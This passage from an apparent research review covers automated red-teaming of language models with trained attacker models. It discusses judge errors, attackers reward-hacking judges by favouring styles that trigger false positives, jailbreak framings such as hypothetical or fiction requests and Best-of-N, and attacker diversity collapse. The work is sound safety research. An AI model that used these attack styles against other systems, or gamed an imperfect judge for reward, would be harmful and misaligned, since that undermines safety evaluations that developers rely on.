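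Liu and colleagues make the same point with an even smaller example, in which a model writes two outputs and each passes or fails on two rewards. If one output fails on both, ordinary GRPO gives the other output the same advantage whether it passes on one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for passing on both as for passing on one.

Separate normalisation also magnifies noise. If the prompt scores in the table were 0.60 and 0.61, the last column would be the same. Even if that difference were noise in the judge's scoring, the attacker would train on it as strongly as on a real one.

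The evidence that GDPO helps red-teaming is still thin. Liu and colleagues tested it on tool use, mathematics and programming. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, replacing GDPO with a weighted sum during co-training raised defenders' average rate of harmful replies to WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, from 21.8% to 30.4%. But this is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

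Normalisation also doesn't stop models from favouring an easy reward over a hard one. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, and the models quickly learned to shorten their answers at the expense of accuracy. Cutting the weight of the brevity reward to three quarters or a half had little effect on how many answers ran over the limit. Giving that reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this change raised one model's accuracy on competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

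A similar imbalance can arise in an attacker, because a tidy message on the right subject is easier to write than one that works. Giving the prompt score only to successful attacks would prevent this, but it would also remove the guidance the score provides early in training, when nearly every attack fails.

### What training does with a judge's mistakes

A judge can mark a harmless reply as a failure of the target (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Training affects the two errors differently.

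The attacker gets the same reward for a false positive as for a real success, and false positives may be much easier to get. Suppose a target complies with one attack in 1,000, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100. Out of 1,000 attacks, the attacker gets about eleven rewards, ten of them for false positives. If some style of attack produces these errors more often than others, training makes that style more common. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The problem gets worse as targets get safer, because real successes become rarer while the judge's error rate stays the same.

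*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes early experiments in which researchers trained an attacker on a single goal and used one of garak's pattern-matching detectors as the reward. The attacks were simpler, and the researchers saw more reward hacking. They found no significant examples of reward hacking after they switched to many goals, each with its own yes-or-no questions. They think detailed instructions and varied rewards kept the attacker from settling on one trick, since a trick that satisfies one set of questions may fail the next. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also generates separate criteria for each goal.

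A false negative is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the results. If four of 16 attacks earn a flag and a fifth draws a harmful reply that the judge misses, the fifth gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the attacks that failed. Training then steers the attacker away from a real weakness. If the judge misses a whole category of harm, the attacker stops eliciting it, and the final report shows no failures of that kind. Most judges in published work are content-safety models, whose training data includes few examples of malware or data theft. An attacker trained with such a judge may also settle on the harm that is easiest to elicit, such as profanity, even if the judge can recognise others.

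A target that judges its own replies may miss some successful attacks, because a model that does not recognise a request as dangerous may well not recognise its own answer as dangerous either. AdvGRPO's attackers were trained with GPT-4.1 as both target and judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* generally got better attackers when the target judged its own replies than when Qwen3-8B judged them, though this may be because two of its three targets were larger than Qwen3-8B.

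### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judges against human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on 100 HarmBench goals, against four openly released models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had rated harmful. The labels ranged from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers used these labels to grade four other judges.

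Many of the judges did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not help. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful reply from Llama above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

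The labels also suggest how many apparent successes were false. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was wrong on about 78% of them. This figure is uncertain because the paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that labels became rarer from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.

False positives changed the ranking of attacks in one comparison. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each goal, had the highest success rate. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack, the share of positive verdicts that people confirmed, and Best-of-N came last. An attack can therefore exploit a judge without any training, by trying often enough. The evidence on optimisation is weaker. People rated replies to attacks from late in an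 optimisation run no more harmful than replies to early ones. However, they saw only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the comparison leaves out any change in how often replies were flagged.

That filter had removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge, so a headline accuracy near 50% doesn't mean that half of all verdicts are wrong. The filter also hid most false negatives. All four judges were specialised classifiers, not frontier models. The labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't have worked, so a judge that looked for usable instructions would disagree with them without being faulty.

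*Learning to Attack and Defend* also used the HarmBench classifier to measure its success rates, including the 91% that one of its attackers reached on HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1. Those attacks were fluent stories and conversations, unlike much of what the human labellers saw, so the classifier's error rates don't carry over directly. But the 91% is based on the classifier's verdicts, and people might call a noticeably different number of the replies harmful.

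### Defining failure from the target's own replies

All these rewards assume that a judge already exists. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, objected that this assumption removes much of the point of red-teaming. If a classifier can already recognise bad output, developers can use it to filter the target's replies or its training data. The objection is strongest for fast, accurate classifiers. A slow filter, or one that blocks many harmless replies, can't replace fixing the model, and developers still need to find out what gets past it. But filtering is a fair baseline, and Casper and colleagues found that red-teaming research rarely considered it.

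One proposed method starts without a classifier. The researchers first sample the target's ordinary output and select a varied subset. People then read it, decide which labels fit what the model produces, and apply them. The researchers train a classifier on the labelled examples. The attacker's reward is the classifier's confidence that a reply is bad, plus a bonus for varied prompts.

In the main experiment, the researchers looked for false statements from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it for interesting facts and kept 20,000 statements, and two people labelled each one. The researchers had planned to use only two labels, true and false by common knowledge, but they added "neither" because the sample contained many statements such as "Rainforests are amazing places". About 60% of the statements were labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither.

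For comparison, a second classifier was trained on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. It classified roughly three quarters of unseen claims correctly, but the attacker trained against it learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably called false. A classifier with only two labels has to assign one of them to nonsense, whereas the new labels include "neither". The attacker trained on the new labels wrote prompts about American politics, and the replies touched on subjects common in misinformation.

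This is good evidence that a ready-made classifier can fail under attack, but weaker evidence that the new one found important falsehoods. The labels covered only statements that most people would know to be false, and a model's more dangerous errors are likely to be ones that most people would believe. The two labellers agreed only 60.5% of the time. The method also works only if the failure appears in ordinary output. False statements were common, but a very rare failure would probably not appear in 20,000 samples, so people would have no examples to define it from.

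### When the target and its reward model fail together

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its scores train the main model. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) attack both models at once. They are concerned about harmful replies that the main model produces and the reward model scores highly, because further training would encourage them.

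The attacker in ARES is an eight-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed. It builds each request from a topic, a persona, a task and a persuasive tactic, and also writes one harmful and one safe reply to it. A judge scores the target's reply from 0, a full refusal, to 5. The reward model scores the two prepared replies, so the test can show whether it misjudges them even when the target refuses.

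The attacker's parameters never change. Instead, ARES adjusts how often it draws each ingredient. If $w$ is an ingredient's current weight, $s_J$ the judge's score and $s_R$ the reward model's score, then after a successful attack the new weight is

$$w' = \min\!\left(w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_J}{5} + 0.2\,\min\!\left(\frac{s_R}{40},\,1\right)\right),\; 0.15\right).$$

An ingredient that leads to the most harmful reply and the highest reward model score gains 40%. One that only defeats the target gains at most 20% plus whatever the reward model adds. The cap of 0.15 keeps any single ingredient from dominating.

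ARES first trains the reward model on the cases that fooled it and then uses the corrected scores to train the target, because starting with the target would mean training it on the faulty scores. The experiment used a small target, Qwen3-1.7B, and a reward model with four billion parameters. After the full repair, using 4,000 discovered failures, the target refused 95% of HarmBench requests, up from 75%. Repairing only the target, with 3,000 failures, brought it to 86%. The full repair reached 91% with only 2,000 failures, so the number of failures doesn't explain the gap. Over-refusal rose slightly, from 7% to 10% of harmless requests.

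In the first round, 63.5% of the attacks exposed a weakness. In a second round, run on the repaired system, 4.3% did. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence of a comprehensive repair, but both rounds used the same kinds of attack and the same judge. If the judge missed a failure in the first round, the repair data would not have recorded it as a failure of the target, and the judge would probably miss it again in the second.

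To check the ARES judge, Liang and colleagues had three security specialists label 100 replies. The specialists agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. This result need not contradict *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because the two studies tested different things. The ARES sample still included plain refusals. Its specialists also worked from the same written policy as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the policy consistently. It is weaker evidence that the policy itself separates safe from unsafe replies correctly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's limitations restrict what ARES can find.

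### Checking the judge

Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' mistakes were far from independent. Judges that judged 51% to 59% of replies correctly overall did so for only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong.

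The researchers also measured agreement, using $1 - H(p)$, where $p$ is the share of judges that label a reply harmful and $H$ is the binary entropy. The measure is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. For several attack goals, agreement was close to 1 even though the judges' verdicts consistently contradicted the human labels. Agreement therefore doesn't show that a verdict is right, but disagreement is still an easy way to find replies that a person should read.

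Testing an attacker with a different judge from the one used in training catches tricks that fool only the training judge. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which calls reward hacking a fundamental challenge for trained attackers, used GPT-4o as the test judge and also compared the automatic scores with human ratings. Using a different judge doesn't help with mistakes that both judges make.

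Researchers can also train a model to look for exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a "hacker" model searches for replies that a reward model overrates, while an auditor estimates the probability $A$ that a reply deserves its score. The hacker's reward includes $\lambda \log A$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An estimate of 0.9 lowers the hacker's reward by about $0.1\lambda$, and an estimate of 0.01 lowers it by about $4.6\lambda$. The hacker therefore has to find exploits that the auditor doesn't yet detect. But the auditor, like the reward model, is learned and makes errors.

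Fixed rules take little compute and behave the same way every time. How easily an attacker can exploit them depends on whether they grant reward or only remove it. When a garak detector supplies the whole reward, the attacker can aim for the pattern it detects. AdvGRPO's rules can only remove reward, so an attacker gains nothing by triggering one and can at worst avoid it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests restricting evaluations to goals on which judges do well. Keeping the 41 easiest of its goals raised average judge accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 53% in one place and 57% in another. Some of that gain is automatic, because the researchers chose the goals by judge accuracy on the same labels. The restriction also leaves out the harms that automatic judges are most likely to miss.

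That leaves human audit, which is much better at finding the judge's false positives than its false negatives. If people read 100 randomly chosen replies that the judge flagged and confirm 50, the judge's precision is probably between 40% and 60%, which is enough to correct an inflated success rate. Finding missed failures takes far more reading. If one unflagged reply in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to read about 3,000 unflagged replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. People also need a clear standard, as the disagreements over GPT-3's statements show.

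*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal before counting it as a success. If only 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags give a 92% chance that the target really failed at least once. But the errors aren't independent if the attacker has learned a single trick. Its ten flagged replies are then likely to be all real failures or all false alarms, so collecting more of them adds little evidence.

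## Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker can settle on a single trick even if its judge never makes a mistake. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the attacker that kept asking about being invisible had found a question that worked, and its reward gave no extra credit for finding another. The mathematics of reward maximisation predicts this outcome, and two experiments from 2026 measured it during training.

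### How the best attack takes over

Suppose an attacker has three types of attack, which succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. If it initially uses the first type for half of its attacks, the second for 30% and the third for 20%, its average success rate is 53%. Replacing any attack of the second or third type with one of the first raises that average, which reaches its maximum of 60% when the attacker uses only the first type. The other two types still work often, but they are 10 and 20 percentage points less likely to succeed than the first.

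Any model that maximises its average reward produces only the output with the highest reward, or only the tied outputs if there are several (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). This would hold even if the model had tried every possible output and a perfect judge had scored each one. Diversity collapse is therefore a separate problem from reward hacking, although an attacker can have both.

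Real training stops long before it reaches the maximum, so the speed of the change also matters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that under idealised training, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a steady rate. Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each attack type by $e^{0.5r}$, where $r$ is its success rate, and then rescales the shares so they add up to 1. The ratio of the first type to the second grows by only about 5% a round, but the first type makes up 78% of the attacks after 20 rounds and 99.6% after 100.

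### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty, the best attack no longer takes over completely. Let $\pi(x)$ be the attacker's probability of producing attack $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ the reference model's probability, and $r(x)$ the expected reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

while the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Adding a term with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(x)$ to zero, gives

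$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for the logarithm gives $\log \pi(x) = \log \pi_0(x) + r(x)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every attack. The last step is to exponentiate both sides and divide by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The ideal attacker therefore multiplies each of its starting probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ makes the evidence count for more.

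For the three attack types above, $\beta = 0.1$ gives factors of $e^6$, $e^5$ and $e^4$, or about 403, 148 and 55. Multiplying these by the starting shares gives 201.7, 44.5 and 10.9, which add up to 257.2. The first type's share is therefore $201.7/257.2$, or 0.78. The table shows the result for several values of $\beta$.

| Penalty strength | First type | Second type | Third type | Average success |
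|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 53.6% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 57.4% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 60.0% |

At $\beta = 0.02$ the attacker has gained seven percentage points of success and lost nearly all its variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers have set, so better optimisation will not cure it. For any two outputs, the formula gives

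$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)} + \frac{r(x_1) - r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the two start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the one with the higher reward ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

The penalty doesn't help rare attacks either. If two attacks earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the rarer attack earns more, $\beta$ determines which becomes more likely. For example, a fourth type of attack that starts with a 1% share but succeeds 70% of the time overtakes the first type only if $\beta$ is below $0.1/\log 50$, or about 0.026. Above that value, the common attack remains more likely, and well below it the attacker uses the rare one almost exclusively.

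*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the solution gives a nonzero probability to every option that the reference model could choose, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That conclusion is true only in a formal sense. At $\beta = 0.02$, only about one attack in 55,000 is of the third type, so a test of a few thousand attacks would probably include none.

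*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that models trained without a KL penalty kept losing diversity, while those trained with one kept some of it but had lower training accuracy. The paper argues that this tradeoff is worthwhile only when the starting model is already capable. Attackers often start out weak, so using a KL penalty to keep one close to its starting point can preserve a wide variety of attacks that mostly fail.

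### From single attacks to whole styles

The worked example makes two simplifications that affect how severe the predicted collapse is. One is that its penalty formula averages the logarithm over the attacker's own output, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect average over the reference model's output. In that case, the solution has the form $\beta\pi_0(x)/(\Lambda - r(x))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first type's share in the example becomes 0.75 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.93 at $\beta = 0.02$. The rarer types fade more slowly than under the original formula, but one type still dominates.

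The other simplification is that all attacks of one type have the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 60% of the wordings in the first type always work and the rest never do, and that the other types split the same way at their own success rates. Every successful wording then earns the same reward, so the penalty preserves their relative frequencies. Even with a very small $\beta$, the first type's share rises only to 57%, leaving 28% for the second and 15% for the third.

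An attacker can't adjust each wording separately, though, because the same parameters produce all of them. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe how training on one output affects others. After a small update based on output $j$, the log-probability of output $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(i) \approx \eta\, A_j\, K_{ij},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_j$ is the advantage of output $j$, and $K_{ij}$ measures how far the same parameter changes would raise the probability of both outputs. If $K_{ij}$ is positive, rewarding one output makes the other more likely too. Huang and colleagues call a group of outputs that respond to training in the same way a strategy. When they tested a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, solutions that used the same method were much more strongly linked than solutions that used different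 methods. If attacks behave the same way, rewarding one successful story will promote other stories, including ones that don't work.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions on the learning rate, output length and clipping, GRPO and two related algorithms will, with high probability, concentrate almost entirely on one strategy. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to $\beta$. In the worked example, with the standard form of the penalty, at least 99% of the attacks are of the first type whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.024.

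The experiments were on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the loss of strategies eventually caused a sudden drop in accuracy. An attacker's success rate may not show this warning sign, because one framing can work for many attack goals. The rate can keep rising even after the attacker has stopped using other framings.

### Measuring the loss of variety

*Learning to Attack and Defend* found that its attackers converged on a narrow set of framings during training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce this with a different defender and a simpler reward. Tava and the earlier paper's researchers all work at Microsoft, so this is not a fully independent replication.

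The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, the defender was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, and the HarmBench classifier was the judge. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 AdvBench goals and trained with GRPO on whether each attack succeeded. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on pairs that favoured a refusal over a harmful answer. To limit over-refusal, it also trained on harmless requests, with pairs that favoured an answer over a refusal. The attacker's instructions included no strategies or examples, so it chose its own strategies. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

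To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 goals that it didn't train on. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, placed each attack in a space where texts with similar meanings tend to be close together. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between pairs of attacks on goal $b$ after $u$ updates. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is the total of these distances divided by the total for the untrained attacker:

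$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks on each goal are as spread out as before training, and an ADR of 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. The measure compares attacks on the same goal, so the attacker can't raise it by writing about different subjects.

After 24 updates, spread had fallen by more than a third in all three runs. Tava measured success against the original, untrained defender, which separates improvement in the attacker from changes in the defender.

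| Run | ADR | ADR for attacks of similar length | First attempts that succeeded, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The third column compares only attacks of similar length, because trained attackers wrote longer messages, about twice as long in two runs, and the encoder tends to place long messages closer together than short ones. This reduced the loss, but it was still about 30%.

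The attacks also became more alike in style. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 63% of late successes according to Tava's automatic labels, up from 14% early in training. But it made up 79% of successes at the end of the first run and only 32% at the end of the third, where three other styles also had sizeable shares. The third run's ADR was just as low, so its attacks must have become more alike in ways that the labels didn't record.

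Variety rose before it fell. In the first run, ADR reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. This is consistent with the theory if the most successful style starts out rare. Suppose there are two styles, and the more successful one grows from 5% to 50% of attacks. The chance that two random attacks differ in style then rises from about 10% to 50%. If that style goes on to make up 95% of attacks, the chance falls back to about 10%. A developer who measured variety only early in training could conclude that training had increased it.

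The uncertainty is probably larger than the reported intervals. Tava decided to stop training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that ADR was clearly below 0.75 in all three runs, and choosing when to stop this way favours a positive result. All three runs also used the same 26 goals to measure variety. The study tested only one way of training, so it couldn't show what caused the loss of variety.

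### Freezing the defender and slowing the attacker

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause by running three versions of the training, each for 24 iterations with one attacker update per iteration. One version kept the co-training from the first study. Another froze the defender, so the attacker always faced the same untrained model. The third kept co-training but halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

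| Version | ADR at iteration 12 | ADR at iteration 24 | Attacks that succeeded at iteration 12 | At iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker with the frozen defender lost variety first, but the co-trained attacker was nearly as repetitive by the end. The difference of 0.033 between their final values is too small to distinguish from chance.

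At iteration 12, the attacker trained at half the learning rate still had almost all its variety, but it had learned much less, with only 16% of its attacks succeeding. Tava therefore also compared the attackers at checkpoints with similar success rates. When between 50% and 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.87 for the co-trained attacker, 0.71 for the slower one and 0.64 for the one with the frozen defender. Each average covers at most four checkpoints, so the order is uncertain. Still, the comparison gives no sign that slower training preserves more variety for a given level of success.

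### Six possible causes

Tava examined six explanations for the loss of variety, and the limit on training data was the easiest to rule out. Each update used a random selection of at most 512 of the roughly 1,170 to 1,490 attacks that carried a training signal. A selection that favoured one style could have narrowed the attacker, but the selected attacks were as varied as the full set and had nearly the same mix of styles.

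A few very large updates could also have pushed the attacker into a narrow range of attacks from which it didn't recover, but Tava rules this out as the main cause. Some updates did move the attacker extremely far from its starting model, including one in the second iteration with the frozen defender. However, the attacker with half the learning rate had no updates that large and still lost about 30% of its variety. Large updates may have contributed early on, because the version with the largest ones was also the first to narrow.

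Part of the apparent loss could come from the measurement. Adjusting for length raised the final ADR from 0.552 to 0.68 for the co-trained attacker, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen defender, and from 0.705 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. Length therefore accounts for part of the decline, and for roughly half of it at the lower learning rate. Tava did not repeat the measurement with a second encoder. A simpler measure, a count of shared three-word sequences, showed no loss, but attacks on the same goal shared so few of these sequences from the start that the count could hardly have detected a loss.

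The openings of the attacks are better evidence, because counting them doesn't require an encoder. The most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of the co-trained attacker's messages between iterations 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% during the last four iterations. Attacks on different goals had also become more alike, which suggests that the attacker was applying the same template to each goal.

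Tava concludes that the attacker's variety can collapse without an adapting defender, and that the defender's updates delayed the loss by about six iterations. ADR first fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with co-training. This is evidence against another explanation for collapse, in which the defender learns to resist one attack after another and leaves the attacker with the few that still work. If that were the cause, freezing the defender should have preserved variety.

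The evidence for a delay is weaker than that comparison suggests. The three runs in the first study used the same co-training procedure, and their ADR first fell below 0.75 after 12, 10 and 11 updates, almost as early as with the frozen defender. At iteration 12, ADR averaged 0.763 across all four co-trained runs, about 0.27 higher than in the frozen-defender version, whereas the gap in the direct comparison was 0.395. Chance differences between runs can also be large. The co-trained and frozen-defender versions had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 by then.

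These results also provide little evidence about stronger defenders. Each defender update had only about 12 training steps, and more than half of the co-trained attacker's messages still worked against the current defender late in training. A defender that blocked the attacker's most frequent attack might have forced it to find others. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that self-play avoided collapse and produced attacks 17.8% more diverse than training against a fixed defender did.

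The two remaining explanations are consistent with each other and with the theory. The first, which Tava calls a success edge, is that some attacks succeed more often than others even when the defender doesn't change. Tava matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. Up to iteration 12, new attacks whose closest match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more successful than the others. This advantage was nearly the same in all three versions, and a defender update didn't noticeably reduce it. Attacks with the most common opening also succeeded 5 to 16 points more often than attacks without it. These gaps are similar in size to the 10-point gap between attack types in the worked example.

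It isn't clear why some styles work better. The defender may really be weaker against them, or the judge may be more likely to mark replies to them as harmful. The second possibility is serious because the judge was the HarmBench classifier, which often disagreed with people in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and nobody checked the verdicts in Tava's experiments by hand. If the judge wrongly marks more replies to one style as harmful, the attacker could be converging on those mistakes, and variety would fall just as it would if the defender were weaker against that style.

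The other explanation is that the reward turns this advantage into repetition. From the first iteration on, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks, with 70% to 93% of its average spread. They were also closer together in all 72 updates of the first study's three runs. A random selection of attacks would on average be as spread out as the full set, so the smaller number of successes doesn't by itself explain the difference. GRPO makes the successful attacks more probable, and the success flag doesn't reward attacks for being different.

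The advantages in the co-trained version show how this could happen. Between iterations 9 and 14, attacks with the common opening had a positive average advantage, so training reinforced them. Once most attacks had that opening, their rewards largely determined the group average, and their own advantage fell to about zero. Attacks without the opening then had an average advantage of −0.12 to −0.18, so training made them less likely even though about half of them still succeeded.

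Tava considers this account consistent with all the records but not proven. The study didn't test whether changing the reward would restore variety, or measure whether an update made particular attacks more probable. One indirect check gave weak support at best. In the first study's runs, styles overrepresented among successes were only slightly more likely to grow in the next iteration, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. An attacker may also get better at a style by using it often, so repetition could explain some of that style's higher success rate.

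Tava chose the main measurements up to iteration 12 in advance, but the extension to 24 iterations and most of the analysis of causes came later. The experiments also covered only single messages from one attacker model to one defender model. An attacker that reads replies might lose variety differently, because it could change course mid-conversation after a refusal.

### More successes, less information

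A developer testing a model can easily miss collapse because the attacker's overall success rate, the usual measure, keeps improving. In 1,000 attacks, the untrained attacker in the worked example succeeds about 300 times with the first type of attack, 150 times with the second and 80 times with the third. After training at $\beta = 0.02$, it succeeds about 598 times with the first type, twice with the second and almost never with the third. The total rises from 530 to 600, but the developer now learns almost nothing about two of the target's three weaknesses.

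The effect is worse if the developer then fixes the weakness the attacks revealed. The same trained attacker, run again, would succeed about twice in 1,000 attempts, so the target would look almost completely secure even though the second and third types of attack would still work 50% and 40% of the time. More training could lead the attacker back to them, but slowly at first, because only about 3% of GRPO's groups of 16 attacks would contain a success.

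Collapse also narrows the data a defender learns from. In Tava's co-trained version, hypothetical framing grew from 16% to 56% of the attacks in the defender's training data over the first six rounds. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that its attackers' narrow range may be why its defenders struggled with DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike the ones they had trained on.

Low variety doesn't always mean poor coverage, because two attacks with the same opening may exploit different weaknesses. Attacks that look different may also exploit the same weakness. ADR measures distances between texts, so a 45% fall doesn't mean that the attacker misses 45% of the failures it used to find. Repetition can also be useful to a developer who wants to know how reliably someone could exploit a particular weakness.

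An attacker can become successful before it becomes repetitive. At iteration 8, Tava's co-trained attacker could reach 92% of the test goals within eight attempts, and its attacks were slightly more varied than before training. At iteration 12, it reached 25 of the 26 goals, with an ADR of 0.891. By iteration 24, it reached all 26 and each attack was more likely to work, but ADR had fallen to 0.552.

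## Methods that keep attacks varied, and how variety is measured

To stop an attacker model from repeating itself, developers first need a way to tell whether it does. Researchers compare the wording or meaning of its attacks, count the strategies it uses, or test how well a target trained on one attacker's output resists another's. These measures can give different results for the same attacks, so a method that appears to increase variety by one measure may show no benefit by another.

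### What counts as a different attack

The simplest measure of variety is word overlap. Self-BLEU calculates roughly what share of each attack's short word sequences also appear in the other attacks, then averages the results. Scores range from 0, when the attacks have no phrases in common, to 1, when they are identical. Self-BLEU takes little compute and needs no language model, but it counts a paraphrase as a new attack. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, one attacker had a Self-BLEU of only 0.42 even though it almost always presented its request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The score also tends to rise as a set grows, because each attack is compared with more others, so comparisons are only fair between sets of the same size.

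Embedding distance compares the meaning of attacks rather than their wording, using their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a sentence encoder produces. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoFiBreak* that this distance mostly reflects the attack goal. They compared attacks on 50 AdvBench goals. With one encoder and one list of strategies, attacks that shared both goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. The average was 0.649 for attacks with the same goal but different strategies, and 0.347 for attacks with the same strategy but different goals. Across two encoders and two strategy lists, changing the goal lowered similarity 2.3 to 5.4 times as much as changing the strategy.

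An attacker that applies one template to a hundred goals can appear varied if researchers pool all its attacks, because the goals differ. On pooled AdvBench attacks, CoFiBreak's attacker and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds attacks from a library of strategies, both had an average distance of 0.372. After Song and colleagues removed the influence of the goal, CoFiBreak's distance was 0.363 and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 0.243. The distance for another attacker, ADV-LLM, fell from 0.305 to 0.004.

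*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* uses a simple method to remove the goal from each attack's embedding. It finds the directions in the embedding space that the goals occupy and subtracts that part from the embedding. Suppose the embeddings had only two numbers, the first recording the goal and the second the style. Attacks at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) have a similarity of 0.84. Removing the first number lowers their similarity to −1. CoFiBreak uses a more thorough method called LEACE, after which no linear predictor can recover the goal from the embedding.

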